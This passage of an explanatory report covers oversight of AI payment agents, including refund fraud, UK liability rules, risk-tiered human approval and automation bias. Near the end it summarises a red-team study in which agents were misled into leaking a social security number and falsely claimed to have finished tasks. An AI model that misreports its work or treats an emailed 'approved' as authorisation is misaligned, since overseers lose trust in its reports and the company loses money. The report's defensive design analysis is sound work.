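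The company can improve on this by letting genuinely urgent payments skip the queue. These are hard to identify because fraudsters nearly always describe their invoices as urgent. The gateway should take the due date from the order that an employee entered and ignore any claim of urgency in the invoice.

An average error rate also obscures the delay's main benefit, which is protection against many errors at once. If the year's errors all occur in one day as 100 wrong payments, a one-day delay could keep the whole £200,000 in the company's account. A treasurer who looked only at a typical month might switch the delay off and leave the company without that protection.

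### Fraud that uses reversals

Easier reversal would help the company when its agent makes a mistake, but it would also help dishonest customers. A buyer could receive goods, claim that an agent had ordered them by accident and take the money back. Sellers would respond by shipping later, charging more or refusing orders from agents. Reversal rules therefore need a way to test such claims. A signed mandate can help because it shows which purchases the buyer authorised.

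Fraudsters can also trick an agent into sending a refund. Suppose a stranger pays £2,000 into the company's account from a stolen bank account, then emails to say the payment was a mistake and asks for the money to be returned to a different account. The agent finds the £2,000 on the statement and sends the refund. When the theft is discovered, the company may have to return the original £2,000 as well. The gateway can prevent this by allowing refunds only to the account the money came from.

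When a recall request comes from outside the company, such as an email that says "please return our duplicate payment," the agent should check the claim against the ledger. The software should apply the same limits and delays to any refund as to other payments.

### Who bears the loss

Someone has to bear the loss of the £10,000 that nobody returned. Under British payment rules, who bears it depends first on whether the customer authorised the payment. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that banks and other payment providers generally bear the loss from unauthorised payments. This test is hard to apply when an agent makes the payment. A person who lets an agent spend £100 a month hasn't specifically approved any one purchase, so it is unclear which purchases would count as unauthorised.

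Malcolm Dowden, an AI lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks the central question is when an agent's payment exceeds the authority the payer gave. He expects the answer to depend on how the Payment Services Regulations 2017's rules on consent interact with the customer's duty to follow the provider's terms and the rules on who pays for unauthorised transactions. A customer who gives her agent a password could therefore have a weaker claim than one who connects it through a channel her bank permits.

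Applied to the treasury agent, the rules give one fairly clear answer and several doubtful ones:

| What happened | Did the company authorise it? | Who probably bears the loss | What is untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used the agent's credential | No | Bank B, unless the contract or the company's conduct changes this | Whether a poorly protected agent credential breaks the bank's terms |
| The agent paid an approved supplier twice, within its limits | Probably | The company | Whether general consent covers a payment with no debt behind it |
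| The agent exceeded its mandate, but Bank B's software allowed the payment | Disputed | Unclear | Whether the mandate or the bank's broader permission defines consent |
| A forged invoice led the agent to pay a fraudster | Probably | The company, unless a fraud scheme covers it | Whether rules written for deceived people cover deceived agents |

In the third case, the parties could even disagree about the size of the claim. Suppose the mandate allows up to €10,000 per payment, and the agent sends a supplier €23,000 for a debt of €2,300. The company could claim the full €23,000, the €13,000 above the limit, or the €20,700 it didn't owe. The company's case is stronger if Bank B had received the mandate and agreed to enforce it. If the treasurer kept the limit in an internal document, the bank can reply that it followed the only permission it had.

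Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* finds no specific guidance on liability when an agent starts a payment, including when it orders too much or pays the wrong merchant. Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators might borrow from their approach to authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. The comparison fits the forged invoice well, but it fits much less well when an agent exceeds its limit on its own, because nobody was deceived.

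The treasury company's claim against its software supplier also depends on the supplier's legal status. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says a firm authorised to start payments through open banking would remain responsible for its systems when they use AI. But Ashurst, another law firm, treats it as an open question whether a company that provides an agent for bank payments needs this authorisation. If the supplier doesn't need it, the claim will depend mostly on the contract between the two companies.

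According to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, a British government consultation in July 2026 asked whether the existing rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised transactions should change for payments by agents. The government wants industry to lead on new standards but has said it is open to legislating.

According to the Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, Britain's competition authority confirmed in March 2026 that existing consumer law applies to purchases by agents. However, many people may expect more help than they would get. Mills found that about 26% of British adults trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, but few realise that the formal routes to recourse don't cover these tools.

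Until the rules are clearer, the treasury company can settle part of the question in its contracts. It can ask Bank B to accept liability for payments above the mandate's limits, and the software supplier to accept liability for duplicates its product causes. It should also check any cap on this liability. If the software supplier caps its liability at a year's fees of £12,000, it would cover the £10,000 of lost duplicates, but less than a quarter of a £50,000 loss.

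## Human approval: which actions can be left to the agent

Contracts determine who bears the loss from a wrong payment, but a person who catches the payment before it goes out prevents the loss. The treasurer can't review all 500 of the agent's daily actions, so the company has to choose which ones require her approval.

### Before, during and after

With approval before an action, the gateway holds a payment until the treasurer releases it. With supervision during a task, the agent keeps working while she watches and can interrupt. With review afterwards, she examines all the payments sent or a sample of them.

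Mills also mentions review by exception, in which a person sees only the cases that a rule picks out, such as payments to a new account. The term can mean either that those payments wait for her approval or that they go through without it, in which case the money may already have been sent by the time she sees them.

In its June draft, the FSB uses "human-in-the-loop" to mean that a person approves every decision, and suggests it where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. "Human-on-the-loop" means that a person steps in periodically or only when necessary. For highly autonomous systems such as agents, the FSB offers "human-in-command", where people decide how much freedom the system gets and set its limits.

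Supervision suits tasks slow enough for a person to intervene. If the agent buys euros in ten purchases, half an hour apart, the treasurer can stop it after the second purchase. If it makes five payments of £2,000 a minute and she needs a minute to spot a problem and press pause, it will have paid out £10,000 by then. The FSB's draft calls real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions impractical as the use of agents grows.

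### The argument for risk tiers

Mills expects retail finance to sort actions into tiers by risk. He doesn't set the case out formally, but it amounts to this:

1. Some tasks are routine and easy to reverse.
2. Errors in those tasks cost little.
3. People's attention is scarce, and overloaded reviewers check badly.
4. So firms should automate those tasks and keep people for actions that are high in value or material to a customer.

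The first premise combines two properties, being routine and being reversible, that often don't occur together. Paying the German invoice is routine, but the company can't reverse it alone, while rewriting the cash forecast from scratch is unusual but easy to undo. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible. The treasury agent's 100 payments are 20% of its actions, so a treasury department can safely leave less to its agent than a typical user can.

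The second premise holds only if nothing else depends on the mistake. In linked systems, the cost of a wrong ledger entry includes any payment the agent makes based on it before someone notices the error.

The third premise is easy to verify, since reviewing all 500 actions at two minutes each would take almost 17 hours a day. Approving only the 20 largest payments would take 40 minutes. If those 20 average £6,000 and the other 80 average £1,000, the treasurer checks £120,000 of the day's £200,000 in payments by reviewing 4% of the agent's actions.

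But the 80 smaller payments go out unchecked, and if errors are spread randomly across invoices, those payments will include 80% of the wrong ones. A fraudster who learns that she doesn't check payments under £3,000 will also request an amount just below that, such as £2,900.

She can improve on this without spending more time by approving the 15 largest payments and five chosen at random from the other 85. If the fraudster sends one forged invoice for £2,900 each day for 20 days, the chance that she sees at least one is 1 − (80/85)²⁰, or about 70%, compared with zero under the threshold alone. She still has to recognise it as a forgery.

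### Where to set the threshold

Approval is worth the trouble when the loss it prevents, on average, exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time. That gives a minimum amount of

A = c / (p × u × d),

where c is the cost of one review, p is the chance that the payment is wrong, u is the share of wrong payments that the company never recovers, and d is the share of wrong payments that the reviewer catches.

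If the treasurer's time costs £60 an hour, a two-minute review costs £2. Suppose that 0.1% of payments are wrong, that without a review the company would lose the money in five out of 12 of those, and that the treasurer catches 80% of wrong payments. On average, a review then saves more than it costs for payments above £6,000. For first payments to a changed account, of which perhaps 2% are wrong, that threshold falls to £300.

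A single threshold for all payments is wasteful. According to TechInformed (2026), the thresholds in the FSB's draft could trigger approval by either one person or two (dual authorisation). CNA reported that the final version has risk-based triggers, which can depend on more than the payment amount. Other factors could include a new payee, an unusual currency or a recent model update.

The formula treats each payment separately, so it undervalues approval when errors cluster. If a model update makes the agent misread every invoice in one layout, reviewing one £2,000 payment from a random sample could alert the treasurer to 100 other affected payments. That is a reason to keep sampling payments of that size even where the formula doesn't justify reviewing them.

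### Three objections to tiers

**An action may be reversible for the firm but not for the customer.** Suppose a bank's agent freezes a customer's account on a Friday because a payment looks suspicious, and a clerk lifts the freeze on Monday. The bank's records are back to normal, but the freeze blocked the customer's deposit on a flat, and the landlord has let the flat to someone else.

Mills's argument allows for this, because he reserves stronger controls for actions that are material to a customer as well as for those of high value. The firm has to judge reversibility from the customer's side, but it often lacks the facts to do so. A bank can't tell from the amount alone whether delaying a £400 payment would be a minor inconvenience or would leave the customer unable to pay the rent. The FSB's draft includes a right to appeal against an AI system's decision, but this helps only if someone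 is available to respond outside office hours.

**Small reversible acts can add up to lasting harm.** An agent might discover that paying suppliers two days late earns a little interest. An apology can easily put right any one late payment. But after a year of late payments, the suppliers stop trusting the company and ask for their money ten working days sooner, and paying on time the next month won't restore the old terms. If the company pays suppliers £200,000 each working day, it now needs another £2 million in cash, which costs £80,000 a year at 4% interest.

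The remedy is to apply approval tiers to totals as well as to individual payments. The software could ask for the treasurer's approval once payments average more than half a day late, whatever the size of each invoice. But someone must first think to measure lateness, and an agent may cause a harm that nobody thought to measure.

**Firms set tiers for single actions, so a reviewer can miss an error made earlier in an agent's sequence of actions.** Suppose ledger entries are in the lowest tier, which nobody reviews, and payments above £6,000 need approval. If the agent records a debt of €920 as €9,200 (£8,000), the treasurer will probably approve the payment because it matches the ledger.

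A company can address this by giving the whole task the approval tier of its riskiest step. The treasurer would then receive the invoice, the order and the agent's earlier steps along with the payment. She could also approve the agent's plan at the start, as long as the software requires her approval again when the plan changes. These controls work only if people notice mistakes in plans and documents that look reasonable.

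### Whether approvers catch errors

There are still few experiments on people supervising agents, so most of the evidence comes from people working with simpler automation. This evidence is about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output over other evidence.

Anthropic's 2026 study examined how people use Claude Code, the programming agent it sells. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. People seem to move from approving each step to supervising the agent as they gain experience. Anthropic did not measure whether they caught more mistakes that way, and the study covered programming, where people can usually undo a bad edit.

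*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment closer to the treasurer's work. The researchers gave 248 people an agent for six everyday tasks, including flight bookings and credit card payments, and varied how much people took part in planning and in carrying out the steps. Taking part helped when the plan was good and the person stepped in where needed. But people readily trusted plans that were plausible but wrong, which weakens the case for approving a plan only once, at the start.

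Experience only partly protects against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
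| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A treasurer should do better than this, because comparing two amounts is easier than classifying a mammogram. But if she caught only 45% of wrong payments, the break-even amount would rise from £6,000 to about £10,700. That is above the gateway's cap of €10,000 a payment, so approving a routine payment would never be worth her time.

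Wrong payments are harder to catch when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wrong payments are even rarer, at 0.1%. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets if they could take back their last answer, although many misses remained in later experiments with harder searches. Letting the treasurer withdraw an approval within ten minutes would have almost no downside and might stop some wrong payments.

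An automated assistant can also make people less watchful. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick put students in a simulated cockpit, some with an aid that usually warned them of events. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it missed, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. If a monitor flags suspicious payments for the treasurer, she may therefore check the unflagged ones less carefully than she did without it.

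These results are a reason for companies not to rely on human approval alone. Approval may still catch some errors, since even the inexperienced radiologists corrected about a fifth of the wrong suggestions.

### Approval that is more than a click

Regulators agree more than they appear to. The FSB wants people to approve high-risk actions but doubts that they can follow agents in real time. These positions are compatible because a person can approve 20 payments a day but can't watch 500 actions. Breeden considers a human in the loop for every agent action "unlikely to be realistic" and thinks finance may need more sophisticated ways to govern agents and hold firms accountable for them. According to National Law Review, the FCA considers meaningful oversight by trained staff good practice and warns against treating it as box-ticking.

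According to the FSB's draft, a reviewer needs the ability, the authority and the incentive to intervene. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary lacks the ability, and one who must ask the finance director before refusing a payment lacks the authority. A clerk whose manager measures her by how quickly she clears the queue has an incentive to approve everything.

The treasury company's approval screen could show the original invoice first and ask the treasurer to type in the amount before it displays the agent's figure. She would then enter €920, and the software would stop the agent's €9,200 payment. Typing takes longer than clicking, so the company can do this for 20 payments but not for 500.

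The draft also recommends rewarding the quality of oversight decisions, tracking when people overrule the AI and assessing whether the overseers are effective. A low refusal rate proves little by itself, because a treasurer who refuses nothing may have a very good agent. At 20 approvals a day and an error rate of 0.1%, a wrong payment reaches her about once every 50 working days. The company can test her as it would an automated monitor, by planting errors, such as one fake wrong payment a day that the software blocks if she approves it. After 50 days, the company can estimate her catch rate from 50 results, and she sees errors often enough to keep expecting them.

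Requiring two approvers helps less than it seems to. If each independently caught 80% of wrong payments, together they would catch 96%. But if the second approver sees the first one's signature, the second may assume that the first has already checked the payment. The software should hide each approver's decision from the other until both have decided.

For the treasury agent, the tiers might look like this:

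| Action | Human role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Record an invoice | Review of a sample afterwards | The company can correct the entry itself, if it does so before payment |
| Move cash between the company's accounts | Review afterwards, within set limits | The money stays with the company |
| Pay a known supplier up to £6,000 | Approval of a random sample | Approving them all costs more than it saves |
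| Pay a known supplier more than £6,000 | Approval before payment | A mistake costs more than the review |
| Make the first payment to a changed account | Approval after a phone call to the supplier | Fraud is much more likely |
| Buy currency in stages | Supervision during the task | The treasurer can stop partway |
| Close an account or take out a loan | Approval by two people | It happens rarely and is hard to undo |

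The company also needs a rule for approval requests that nobody answers. If a request expires at 18:00, the payment should remain on hold. If the system instead releases payments after an hour without a response, people can review them only after they have been sent.

### Agents as "synthetic employees"

Companies already have ways to supervise workers who make mistakes, and the FSB's June draft suggested adapting human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final version dropped the idea. TechInformed connects the phrase with managing agents' identities and access rights and assigning responsibility for them.

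Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, similarly propose that firms distinguish what an agent can access from what it is authorized to do, just as an employee can have a key to the storeroom without being allowed to take the stock. They also recommend using technical safeguards alongside written instructions. For an agent that exceeds its authority, they recommend a range of responses, from narrowing its permissions to reconfiguring or retraining it, suspending it and finally decommissioning it.

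Much of this also works for the treasury agent, which can have a written role, a supervisor in the finance department, a spending limit and a procedure for suspension. Chandrasekhar and colleagues suggest testing agents regularly under realistic and adversarial conditions, including checking whether they defer to human approval. An agent is easier to test than a clerk because the company could send a copy of it 500 forged invoices overnight.

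The threat of punishment that makes employees careful does not work on an AI agent. Rees Davies and Perriment (2026), lawyers at Carey Olsen, point out that an agent can't go to prison, lose its reputation or forfeit a professional licence. A clerk who might lose her job has a reason to be careful even when nobody is checking. With an agent, deterrence has to work on the people who build and deploy it, and they may not be watching when it makes a payment.

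An agent also lacks professional judgement, or at least can't be relied on to exercise it. Rees Davies and Perriment describe an employee at a payments company whose new customer has perfect paperwork but gives answers that don't quite match it. She stops, although no procedure requires her to, because she can imagine the consequences. They argue that an agent's restraint comes only from instructions, permissions and limits set beforehand. This overstates the case, because a capable model may well detect the mismatch and flag it. But the company can't count on that every time, so the gateway needs explicit triggers for approval.

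Their article also warns that agents may treat an urgent request as an authorized one. It cites *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that had email accounts and control of computers. One agent refused to give out a social security number and then forwarded an email that contained it. Others claimed to have finished tasks that they had not. A well-designed treasury agent should do better, since these agents were under deliberate attack and had unrestricted access to their systems. But the treasurer should still trust the bank's record of a payment over the agent's report. Her approval should count only if it comes through the gateway, so that the agent can't accept an email reading "approved, please hurry" in its place.

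The comparison with a clerk is also misleading because an agent can have many copies. Suspending a careless clerk stops that clerk's mistakes, and the other clerks have different weaknesses. But if a company runs four copies of a treasury agent, suspending one leaves three that may share its fault. A model update also changes every copy at once, including those at other companies, while retraining a clerk changes only one person.

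Probation needs adjusting for the same reason. A clerk who takes 50 actions a day completes 3,000 in a three-month trial of 60 working days. The agent completes as many in six days, but those days may not include a month-end, a VAT payment or a German public holiday. The company should therefore keep the agent's approval thresholds low for at least a full quarter, however many actions it has completed, and lower them again when the model changes.
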